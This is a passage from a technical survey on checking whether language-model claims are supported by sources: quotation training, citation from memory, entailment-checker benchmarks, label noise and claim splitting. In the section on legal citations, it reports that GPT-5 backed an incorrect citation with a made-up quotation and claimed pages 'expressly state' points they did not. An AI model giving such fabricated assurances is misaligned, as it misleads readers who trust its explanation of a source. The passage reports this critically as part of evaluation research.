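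Models can also quote without retrieving anything, because they have memorised parts of their training text. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to do this more often. Their measure is the share of all 25-character strings in a response that also appear in Wikipedia:

score = (25-character strings found in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the response)

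For each question, they sampled several responses, paired one that quoted a lot with one of similar length that quoted less, and trained the model to prefer the first. This raised the score of a small Llama 2 model from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions from Google users, and from 25.7% to 59.2% when the model had to continue Wikipedia passages. When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model named LeBron James, with four, but said in the same sentence that Bill Russell had won five. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, largely in Wikipedia's words.

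The training also raised the share of true answers on the set where GopherCite had done poorly, from 54.2% to 61.8%, although the answers became slightly less informative. Copying from a good encyclopedia seems to help a model get things right. But the score is a weak check on any one sentence. Suppose the trusted collection contains only "Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System", and a model writes "Titan is the largest moon in the Solar System". That sentence contains 21 strings of 25 characters, of which 16 match, so the false sentence scores 76%. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish many short matches from a few long ones, and they leave it to later work to reward quotations for being complete and useful in context.

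### Citing without a search

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether a model needs to retrieve documents when it answers. Retrieval takes time, depends on outside services and can bring in irrelevant pages. By their estimate, a typical RAG method also needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question. They propose teaching the model during training which document each fact came from.

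The simplest way to teach a model to cite documents from its training is to append the title to each document and continue training on the result. Huang and colleagues call this *passive indexing*. It works poorly because the model learns to connect the title with the document's exact wording, and often fails when an answer puts the fact differently. Their alternative, *active indexing*, adds generated exercises that link titles to facts and facts to titles. Some name a document and ask about a fact, such as who discovered Ganymede according to the article "Ganymede". Others combine related excerpts from several documents into a question and an answer with a title after each statement. These exercises added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million. A final round of training teaches the model to answer with citations, and the software restricts those citations to titles that exist.

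Active indexing raised the share of correct citations from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 2.4% to 32.6% on questions about scientific papers, and from 2.4% to 24.4% on questions about invented documents the model could not have seen before. The share rose less on Wikipedia questions, from 24.1% to 30.9%, probably because Wikipedia titles are easy to guess. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia questions and zero on those about scientific papers, although Huang and colleagues could not restrict it to real titles.

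These results show that the training works, but accuracy is still far too low for a reader to rely on the citations. About two out of three citations to scientific papers were wrong, though the scoring accepted only one paper per question and may have rejected others that also supported the answer. The main difficulty was recalling the right title from a question and answer, rather than memorising the documents. On the invented documents, the model named the right title 95.2% of the time when it saw the full text, but only 54.2% of the time when it saw a question and its own answer. Larger models and more exercises both improved the results. Even a correct citation of this kind identifies only a whole document, so the reader still has to find the relevant line.

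Huang and colleagues see citing from a model's memory mainly as a complement to retrieval. In their tests, it did better than RAG when the retrieved documents were poor and worse when they were good. Systems that combined the two generally did best.

### Objections from both sides

Advocates of checking text part by part can accept these methods but dispute that they leave little to check. Selecting, grouping, fusing and writing can each introduce errors, and *GenerationPrograms*, the most carefully controlled method here, still tests its steps for entailment. Advocates can also point out that much of the text people want checked already exists. A lawyer with a finished draft, for example, cannot choose its sources in advance. Confining a model to a few passages may also make it leave out something true and useful that the search missed.

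A supporter of the middle course would answer that checking is much easier when each sentence comes with its evidence. The checker doesn't have to search the web or guess which part of a long document the writer meant. It still has to judge whether the evidence is enough, and the clinical test suggests that this judgement matters a great deal.

Advocates of direct retrieval object to letting a model write the answer at all. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACL-Verbatim* that RAG systems still hallucinate, and that having to check every answer independently defeats the purpose of using them in medicine, law or finance. Their system searches research papers on language technology and returns only exact passages from them. They call this question answering without hallucinations, which is a fair description if hallucination means invented wording.

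Choosing what to quote proved difficult, however. Recski and colleagues had researchers mark the useful words in 100 retrieved chunks of papers, and compared these with the words that different models selected. The best model reached an F1 of 53.6, and the best large language model they tried reached 48.7. For one query, the annotators kept a single sentence from a 4,700-character description of an algorithm, but three quarters of another paper's introduction. A system that quotes the wrong sentence fails to answer the question, even though it has invented nothing.

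## How accurate entailment models are

Both part-by-part checking and writing methods that test their own steps depend on an entailment model's judgments. The model can waste the reader's time by rejecting supported statements, or give the reader false confidence by accepting unsupported ones. These errors are hard to measure because the people who supply the correct answers also make mistakes.

### Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite

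Kamoi and colleagues' 2023 Wikipedia dataset was an early test on realistic text. The cited pages often supported only part of a sentence, so a model could not do well just by recognising the topic. The scoring counted partial support as no support. The best model trained on other entailment data reached an F1 of 64.3 on whole claims and 83.4 on subclaims, while people scored 83.3 and 94.4 on a sample of 50 claims.

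Further training on the Wikipedia data raised the model's scores to 72.1 and 87.3. Its accuracy on subclaims was then 85.0%, compared with about 94% for people.

Models lagged further behind people at picking the supporting sentences out of the cited pages. The best F1 scores were 67.4 for claims and 58.6 for subclaims, while people scored 90.9 and 91.6. Poor retrieval explains only some of the wrong verdicts. When Kamoi and colleagues gave the trained model the right sentences, its F1 rose by 5.9 points on claims but only 1.4 on subclaims, so most of its errors on subclaims came from misjudging evidence it already had. GPT-4, also given the right sentences, scored 91.1 on 100 subclaims, close to the human figure, but only 61.0 on 100 whole claims.

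Much of the difficulty comes from inference. Kamoi and colleagues looked at 127 subclaims and found that 52.8% required the reader to infer something about the situation, not just recognise a paraphrase, compared with 24% and 8% in two older collections. The passage about Ganymede is an example. According to it, Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610, and Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System, with Titan second.

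The passage clearly supports "Ganymede is larger than Titan", though it never compares the two moons directly. It arguably supports "Galileo had a telescope in 1610", since nobody would expect him to have found the moon without one. It does not support "Galileo was the first person to see a moon of Jupiter", although many readers would guess that he was. A model that relies on matching words will reject the first statement, and one that accepts anything plausible will accept the last. People also differ somewhat on which statements count as supported.

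### Training a small model on artificial errors

Entailment models need examples of subtle errors to learn from, and real ones are expensive to collect. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, had GPT-4 produce them. One of their two methods starts from a claim:

1. A language model splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together.
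3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document but leaves out one of the sentences. If the fact no longer follows from what remains, this document does not support the claim.

For the fact that Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System, the two sentences might be "Only one moon is larger than Titan" and "Ganymede is larger than Titan". Neither sentence proves the fact alone. The training data therefore pair the same claim with two very similar documents, one that supports it and one that does not, and a model cannot tell them apart by topic or vocabulary.

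The other method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, and a program deletes the section's sentences one at a time to find which facts in the summary lose support.

Tang and colleagues trained small models on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. They tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets of human verdicts. The verdicts cover summaries of news and meetings, answers from search engines and language models, and Kamoi and colleagues' Wikipedia claims. A model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the ten datasets.

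In one of the paper's examples, a summary says that some airlines call weather and labour problems "beyond their control, but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert disagrees only about labour. To find the error, a checker has to recognise that the expert's three words "Weather, I understand" concede the airlines' point about weather.

The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7. GPT-4 scored 75.3, at hundreds of times the cost, and the best earlier small checker scored 70.4. Careful training data thus made a small model about as accurate as a very large one, though both got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, judged by the human labels.

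### How good are the human labels?

Some of those apparent errors were correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks make up the current version of LLM-AggreFact, which gained a dataset after the MiniCheck paper, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The other three test scientific claims and multi-step reasoning.

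Seo and colleagues had four language models judge every example and give reasons. They kept the cases in which a model contradicted the human label, then had other prompted models discard any verdict with incomplete or faulty reasoning. Two researchers read each of the 344 remaining examples. The human label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of the full set), and 159 cases (9.1%) were ambiguous. The language model was plainly wrong in only 68.

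Cleaning up the labels changed both the scores and the rankings. These are macro F1 scores for models that received instructions but no worked examples:

| Checker | Original labels | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 |

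MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine models compared. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7, the best result in the study. Worked examples helped nearly every model, probably because they show what counts as supported more clearly than a written rule does.

The label cleaning somewhat favours large language models. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one of four such models disagreed with it, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four accepted. They left those four models out of the comparison, but similar models probably make similar mistakes, which MiniCheck may not share because it was trained differently. This bias could explain some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten-point rise.

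MiniCheck's weakness at multi-step reasoning is harder to explain away. On the cleaned examples from LLM-AggreFact, it scored 82.0, against 85.4 for o1 with worked examples. It fell further behind on Hover, where the evidence for a claim is spread over several Wikipedia articles (74.9 against 85.3), and on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data (59.3 against 75.1). Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on artificial claims that link facts from several articles. This training raised the model's score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. Small models can evidently learn to do multi-step reasoning better than MiniCheck does, but the CoverBench score is still poor.

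### What ambiguity does to the ceiling

Careful readers can reach different verdicts on an ambiguous example. In one case, the question was whether a text about "United" supports a statement about "the Red Devils". A football fan who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname would say yes, but an annotator who doesn't know it would say no. Other cases involved vague words, pages that gave only part of a person's name, or numbers such as 1,000.3 that a statement had rounded to 1,000.

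Wrong labels and ambiguous examples limit any benchmark score. On the original test by Seo and colleagues, a perfect checker would match the label on the 1,473 clear and correctly labelled examples, disagree with all 117 wrong labels, and match perhaps half of the 159 ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of about 89%. A checker could score higher only by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

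The 89% applies only to this sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their figure of 16% faulty examples to the full benchmarks, because they had already removed about 42% of the statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify when read alone. Everyday text contains many such statements, so the true share of unclear cases could well be higher.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the cleaned examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. A better model would not settle whether a source figure of 1,000.3 supports a claim of "1,000", because that depends on what the reader needs the number for. In such cases, a checker is more useful if it shows the reader the passage instead of forcing a yes or no.

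### Where models stand in late 2026

Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top five systems on its public leaderboard scored between 78.5 and 79.5 on 15 November 2026, about four points above GPT-4's result in 2024. All five are *decision models*, a new type that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines the verdicts of three models, scored 79.51. They sell it, but they have published all 29,320 verdicts so that others can check the score. The score's margin of error is about one point either way, so the ranking of the top systems means little.

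Scores vary widely across the datasets in the average. On ExpertQA, a dataset of language models' answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the leading systems of 2026 score between 59.0 and 60.6. Two years of progress in models have barely changed the scores, which suggests that the problem is in the labels. Seo and colleagues' review supports this. Of the 100 ExpertQA examples they checked, 14 were ambiguous, and cleaning reduced the number in the unsupported class from 50 to 29. On REVEAL, which tests the steps in models' written reasoning, the leading systems score around 90.

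General-purpose frontier models do about as well as the specialised ones. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. It scored 73.8 at a low reasoning setting and 74.1 at a high one, while Jev, a far cheaper decision model, scored 73.3. The margin of error is about five points. They instructed GPT-6 Astra not to write out any reasoning, so the test probably understates what it can do. Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.6 for an unnamed frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims.

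On this benchmark, a current frontier model agrees with the human label about 75 to 80% of the time, when supported and unsupported claims count equally. Its accuracy on clear-cut statements must be a good deal higher, because the best model in the 2025 study reached 88.7 on cleaned labels and there is no reason to think its successors are worse.

Models with the same score can make very different mistakes. Of 198 unsupported claims, GPT-6 Astra at the low setting passed 28 and Jev passed 46, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected 25 more supported claims than Jev did. Jev's errors are probably worse for a hospital, while an editor with a long manuscript might prefer them. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same pattern in older checkers. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo correctly passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, and a version of MiniCheck with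 the same balanced accuracy had nearly the reverse figures. Godbole and Jia advise testing a checker against human verdicts on any new kind of text before using it on that text.

### Right topic, wrong page

Bad labels don't explain all the remaining errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and deliberately introduced errors. In the easy version the citation pointed to a different case, and in the hard version it pointed to the wrong page of the right case. The model received the legal text and the content of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the point.

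The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case. They caught fewer citations to the wrong page, 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, one of the strongest, caught 59.8% of the wrong pages in opinions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1% but caught 36.5% of the wrong pages. Newer models exist, and a wrong page can support the point by chance, so the real gap may be smaller. In a small sample, legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of Verma's labels.

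GPT-5 accepted one citation for the principle that courts must analyse statements in context, although the altered page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. It justified this with a quotation that was not on the page. In about two thirds of its misses, GPT-5 gave a similar assurance that the page "expressly states" the point. A reader who relied on the explanation without opening the page would be worse off than with no explanation.

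Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic. In court opinions, this raised GPT-5.4's catch rate to 73.2%, but also its false alarm rate to 19.5%. The instruction had made the models more likely to reject any citation, including good ones.

Godbole and Jia report a related bias in their five checkers. When an unsupported claim in a summary or a long answer used mostly the source's own words, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They also tended to reject supported claims that used very different words from the source. A checker with this bias could miss the unsupported claim "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere", because every word in it appears in the passage.

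### Small systems on ordinary hardware

Some operators cannot send documents to a frontier model, and confidential records may have to stay on their own machines. HallDetect, by Oukelmoun and colleagues, runs locally on a consumer graphics card and flags whole responses that contain an error. On news summaries, its F1 was between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on which language model extracted the claims. It caught at least 96% of the summaries with errors, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged had errors. An older method that compares a summary with several freshly generated ones had about the same recall, but its F1 was 0.03 to 0.05 lower.

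On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's best F1 was 0.362, and nearly four out of five alarms were false. This is largely because HallDetect flags a response as soon as one claim looks more contradicted than supported. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck and call that comparison their most important next experiment. Until someone runs it, HallDetect's results are a poor guide to the best that a small system can do.

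### Scientific text

Published results for scientific claims range from poor to nearly perfect, mostly because of how the organisers built the tests. SciHal 2025 was a competition to classify claims from an AI research assistant as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable, given scientific abstracts. The winning entry, described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), combined three small models trained on the competition's data and scored a weighted F1 of only 0.60. With only a prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o 0.43.

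The test set contained only claims on which a subject expert and a language model had disagreed, so it lacked the easy ones. It also had three classes instead of two, and Schopf and colleagues found nearly identical cases that annotators had labelled "contradicted" one time and "unverifiable" another. The large models followed the definitions in the prompt, while the small ones could learn the annotators' inconsistent habits from the training data. This is a good reason to collect a few hundred local examples before choosing a checker, but it does not show that small models understand science better.

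At the other extreme, *SciTrue* (2026) describes a winning entry to SciClaimEval, another competition on scientific claims. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, the system scored 96.2 on the development data, and an audit attributed most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. But the measure scored examples in pairs, and the system used the benchmark's pairing of claims, which a checker in everyday use would not have. The two competitions therefore give little indication of how often a checker will be right about a typical sentence in a literature review.

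### When most statements are supported

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a text has 100 subclaims, 10 of them unsupported, and the entailment model correctly classifies 80% of each group. It flags 8 of the 10 unsupported subclaims, but also 18 of the 90 supported ones, so only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, are correct. An operator who deleted everything flagged would remove 18 supported subclaims along with the 8 unsupported ones, and 2 unsupported subclaims would remain.

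In general, if u is the share of subclaims that are unsupported, c is the share of those that the model catches, and k is the share of supported subclaims that it correctly passes, then:

share of flags that are right = c × u / (c × u + (1 − k) × (1 − u))

An answer with many subclaims is more likely to get a false flag than a single subclaim is. If an answer has 20 subclaims, all supported, and each has an independent 80% chance of avoiding a false flag, the chance that all of them avoid one is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%.

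The table repeats the calculation for a model that is right 95% of the time, and for one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested, which passed 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones:

| Per 100 subclaims, 10 of them unsupported | 80% on both classes | 95% on both classes | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 8 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| False alarms | 18 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
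| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 68% | 40% |
| Errors missed | 2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Chance that 20 supported subclaims get no false flag | 1% | 36% | 10% |

The checker becomes useful to an editor at 95% accuracy, when two out of three flags would point to a real problem. But the share of false flags rises as the writing improves. If only 2 subclaims in 100 are unsupported, 72% of the 95% model's flags are false.

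Errors within one answer are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads a source's style or a pronoun may wrongly flag several subclaims for the same reason. False alarms would then affect fewer answers, although the overall share of false flags would stay the same.

Missed errors also add up across an answer. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims in interview summaries by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

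The low share of correct flags also appears in real data. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore does well on it, with a balanced accuracy of 87.8. The rates that Hobbs and Hinson report imply that it flagged about 3,400 claims, of which only about 1,150, or a third, were labeled unsupported.

Its passes deserve more trust. Across the whole benchmark, its two decision models both confidently passed 5,911 claims, and the human labels agreed on 98.7% of them. An operator could reasonably accept such claims and have people check the rest, though that was still four out of five claims in this benchmark.

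## Whether splitting sentences improves the verdict

Splitting a sentence gives an entailment model simpler statements to judge, but also more of them, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Researchers who compared split sentences with whole ones have reported gains, losses and no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which sentences they tested, how they combined the verdicts and what evidence they supplied with each part.

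### Gains for a smaller model

Kamoi and colleagues ran the same entailment models twice on the same sentences. In one run, the models scored each sentence whole. In the other, they scored the parts GPT-3.5 had written for each sentence, and the harmonic mean of those scores became the sentence's score.

They compared the runs by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen supported sentence higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the pass mark.

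| Test data | T5-Large, whole | T5-Large, split | T5-3B, whole | T5-3B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Fact-checking claims | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Paraphrases | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| News summaries | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

T5-Large gained about four points on average from splitting sentences. T5-3B, which has roughly four times as many parameters, gained about one, and only its gain on fact-checking claims was statistically significant. Splitting also helped a better-trained model less. On the Wikipedia sentences, a T5-3B model trained only on that data rose from 82.0 to 88.0 with splitting, while one also trained on a general entailment collection rose from 88.2 to 89.7.

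The test conditions favoured splitting. Kamoi and colleagues used only the 500 longest fact-checking claims and the 500 longest paraphrases, and their Wikipedia data excluded sentences that did not split. The correct answers for the Wikipedia sentences also came from human verdicts on the same parts, which helps a method that judges those parts. The answers in the other three collections did not come from such verdicts, and splitting still improved T5-Large's results on all three.

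### Little change on a broader benchmark

*MiniCheck* reaches the opposite conclusion. Tang and colleagues used Kamoi and colleagues' prompt to split the claims in LLM-AggreFact, except for one dataset that already consisted of single facts. A claim passed only if all its parts passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7 to 73.3. Across the eight checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, so Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

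The strict rule probably explains some of the difference. Balanced accuracy counts every good sentence that the rule wrongly fails as an error, whereas AUROC does not change when all sentences' scores drop alike. Tang and colleagues also did not select their claims for length. They had trained MiniCheck on examples that require it to check every fact in a sentence, so it may already do much of what splitting is meant to do. But splitting does not always help weak checkers, since the checker that lost 3.3 points was one of the least accurate.

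Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why studies disagreed about whether splitting helps. They describe a trade-off: simpler statements are easier to judge, but the splitter adds noise. It can cut too finely, lose context or leave it unclear what a pronoun refers to. If that noise causes more errors than the simpler statements prevent, the verdict gets worse.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the prompts that FActScore and VeriScore use to split answers into parts. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, FActScore's prompt produced about 73 parts per answer, and the verdicts on whole answers had a balanced accuracy of 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. VeriScore's prompt produced 28 parts and reached 52.2%. On shorter answers from ChatGPT, the two prompts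 produced 8.9 and 6.7 parts and reached 53.9% and 59.6%. Verdicts were better when there were fewer parts, but VeriScore's prompt also skips statements that can't be checked, so the number of parts may not be the only reason.

### The same text with different scores

Wanner and colleagues also scored the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, with different splitters, and the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the splitter.

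The lowest score came from a splitter based on grammatical parsing, which produced parts such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of its parts. The other splitters scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, so the choice among reasonable splitters changed the average by about two points.

The choice of splitting method could still change a ranking. With the finest splitter, which produced 43.5 parts per biography, Alpaca 65B scored 44.0% and InstructGPT 40.1%. With Kamoi and colleagues' prompt, InstructGPT came out slightly ahead, 43.2% to 42.8%, probably because FActScore penalises short texts and this prompt produced only about 11 parts from the average Alpaca 65B biography.

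Wanner and colleagues prefer the splitter that divides text most finely. They wrote its worked examples by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts, so that each part states one property of a thing or one relation between two things. It produced the most parts that the original sentences supported, an average of 42.3 per biography. That is a good reason to use it for locating errors, but not evidence that its FActScores are the most accurate, because they did not compare the scores with human verdicts. Their advice to delete any part that the original sentence does not support is easier to accept, since checking such a part means checking a claim the text never made.

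### Giving each part its own evidence

Splitting a claim does not by itself show the model which evidence is relevant to each part. A subclaim about one detail may come with the same articles as the full claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that this explained many of the conflicting results.

They collected 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about five breaking news events, together with news articles published within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the claims into 1,169 subclaims, and people checked the splits. Three doctoral students then labelled each subclaim true, false or unverified, and marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label. On subclaims that more than one student labelled, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

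Next, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, judged whether each full claim was true or false. It always saw the claim, but the researchers varied what came with it:

| Material given with the claim | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, no subclaims | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Subclaims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 | 0.656 |
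| Subclaims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Subclaims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Subclaims with Qwen's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Subclaims with Qwen's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 | 0.643 |

Splitting helped most when each subclaim came with its own evidence and a human verdict. Macro F1 then rose by 0.063, and the model corrected about twice as many errors as it introduced. When the same evidence was repeated for each subclaim, macro F1 rose by only 0.023, which could be due to chance.

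Much of the improvement came from the human verdicts, which gave the model most of the answer. When Akhter and colleagues removed them but kept the evidence matched to subclaims, macro F1 fell below the score for the unsplit claim, though balanced accuracy stayed slightly above it.

A real checker has to supply its own verdicts. With Qwen's verdicts and repeated evidence, balanced accuracy dropped to 0.441, worse than guessing. With matched evidence, macro F1 was 0.032 higher than without splitting, but results varied between runs by about that much. People had chosen that evidence, and an automatic system would make mistakes in choosing it too.

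Two other collections had no human-marked evidence, so Akhter and colleagues could test splitting only with subclaims that had no verdicts of their own and with the same evidence repeated for each. On 1,181 claims on many subjects, each with six to ten sources, splitting lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be due to chance.

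The type of mistake mattered as well. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen's verdicts on subclaims with those of a smaller network trained on tweets and news articles. The network was much worse at judging subclaims, with a macro F1 of 45.8% against Qwen's 56.9%. Yet when the final judgement used matched evidence, the score for full claims was 0.584 with the network's verdicts, close to the 0.596 with Qwen's. The researchers attribute this to the network labelling 35.0% of subclaims "unverified", compared with only 15.8% for Qwen. A confident error pushes the final model towards the wrong verdict, while an "unverified" label leaves it free to rely on the other evidence.

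That is plausible, and a good reason to let a checker leave doubtful parts undecided, but the evidence is indirect. The network's final score varied by 0.120 between runs. The network was cautious, but it identified only 3.9% of the false subclaims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen.

In these experiments, the checker already had the articles. When a checker has to search for sources, splitting sentences may be worthwhile if only because it helps find them, as *MiniCheck* also acknowledges.

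### Putting the sentence back together

Splitting can also discard relations that the sentence's meaning depends on. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how much this can reduce accuracy. They had language models divide each claim by who, what, when, where, why and how, and copy a passage that supported or contradicted each element. A claim passed if the passages covered its elements and the contradictions did not outweigh the support.

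As with question-and-answer pairs, each element can match the source even when the combination is wrong. The problem is worse with several documents, because each may support one element while describing a different event.

On FEVER, a collection of short claims based on Wikipedia, this rigid splitting cut Gemma2-9B's accuracy by 27.6 points, from 88.7% to 61.1%, and Qwen3-4B's by 23.6 points. Accuracy fell most on short claims, probably because they had little to divide.

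Dey and Collomosse's fix is to keep the extracted passages but have the model check whether any of them supports or contradicts the claim as a whole, and change the verdict if necessary. This raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy to 78.7% and Qwen3-4B's to 84.5%. They tested three models on four collections, and rigid splitting reduced accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. Across those ten, the fix recovered 53.2% of the loss.

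A less rigid splitter avoided most of the drop in scores. With ordinary atomic facts, which leave a simple claim nearly whole, Gemma2-9B scored 93.3% on FEVER, better than without splitting. Across the eight combinations Dey and Collomosse report for atomic facts, four improved and four got worse, with an average gain of about 0.3 points. GPT-4 gained the same amount in the *MiniCheck* test.

Splitting had a clearer effect on the evidence behind the verdicts. Dey and Collomosse used a separate entailment model to test whether the passages cited for a "supports" verdict entailed the claim. When Llama 3.1 8B judged a set of claims directly with retrieved evidence, it was right 67.4% of the time, but its citations passed this test for only 29.7% of its "supports" verdicts. With rigid splitting and the repair, accuracy fell to 53.8%, while the share of "supports" verdicts with adequate citations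 rose to 68.1%. Better citations may matter more to a reader who intends to open the source, but a 14-point loss of accuracy is hard to justify in a system that deletes sentences automatically.

### Training the splitter for its checker

The best size for a part may depend on the model that judges it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) measures size by *atomicity*:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the statement)

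A single fact has an atomicity of 0, and a statement with two facts has an atomicity of 1. The entailment models in that study did not do best at 0, the level FActScore's prompt aims for. The proposed remedy is a small trained program that decides how far to split, without changing the splitter or the entailment model. *CREDENCE* (2026) instead sets formal limits on splitting.

Magomere and colleagues went further and trained the splitter itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It first learned from about 13,700 examples written by a model fifty times its size. In these, the larger model picks out what is checkable in a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, notes relations such as cause and time, and only then splits it. The small model then practised on sentences with known verdicts and received a reward for correct formatting, for well-formed subclaims and for helping the entailment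 model reach the right answer. The last reward is:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the geometric mean of the entailment scores for the parts, and y is 1 if people judged the sentence supported and 0 otherwise. With the invented scores used earlier for the three Ganymede parts, p is 0.42. The whole sentence is unsupported, so y is 0 and the reward is 1 − 0.42², or 0.82. If another split hid the unsupported claim and raised p to 0.70, the reward would fall to 0.51.

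The trained splitter reached an average balanced accuracy of 71.37% over six tests. The same model scored 69.55% with VeriScore's prompt and 64.31% with FActScore's, which produced nearly three times as many parts. A 405-billion-parameter model scored 70.50% with the new prompt and no training, so training made up for the splitter's much smaller size.

Magomere and colleagues compared ways of splitting sentences but did not test unsplit sentences, so these figures do not show that splitting improved the verdict. Four of the six tests also used biographies like those in the reward training. On the other two, the trained splitter had a slightly lower macro F1 than the same model with only the prompt (67.2 against 68.6 on ChatGPT's answers, and 59.2 against 60.0 on Copilot's).

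When the researchers rewarded the splitter only for formatting and the entailment model's success, it learned to split less. Macro F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on one set of biographies but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on ChatGPT's answers to other questions. The splitter had apparently adapted to how the entailment model handled biographies. The extra reward for well-formed subclaims and the larger model's examples limited this effect, but an operator who changes the entailment model or the type of text would still need to retest the splitter.

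Splitting too little can let unsupported answers through. Magomere and colleagues also tested the method from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, which produced an average of only 1.7 parts per input. On Copilot's long answers, it passed 93.7% of the supported answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. Their own splitter passed 61.1% and caught 50.0%. Neither is a useful checker of long answers.

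### Whether the right number of parts can be known in advance

If over-splitting and under-splitting both do harm, the number of parts a sentence is split into matters, but people and models often disagree about it. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those cases.

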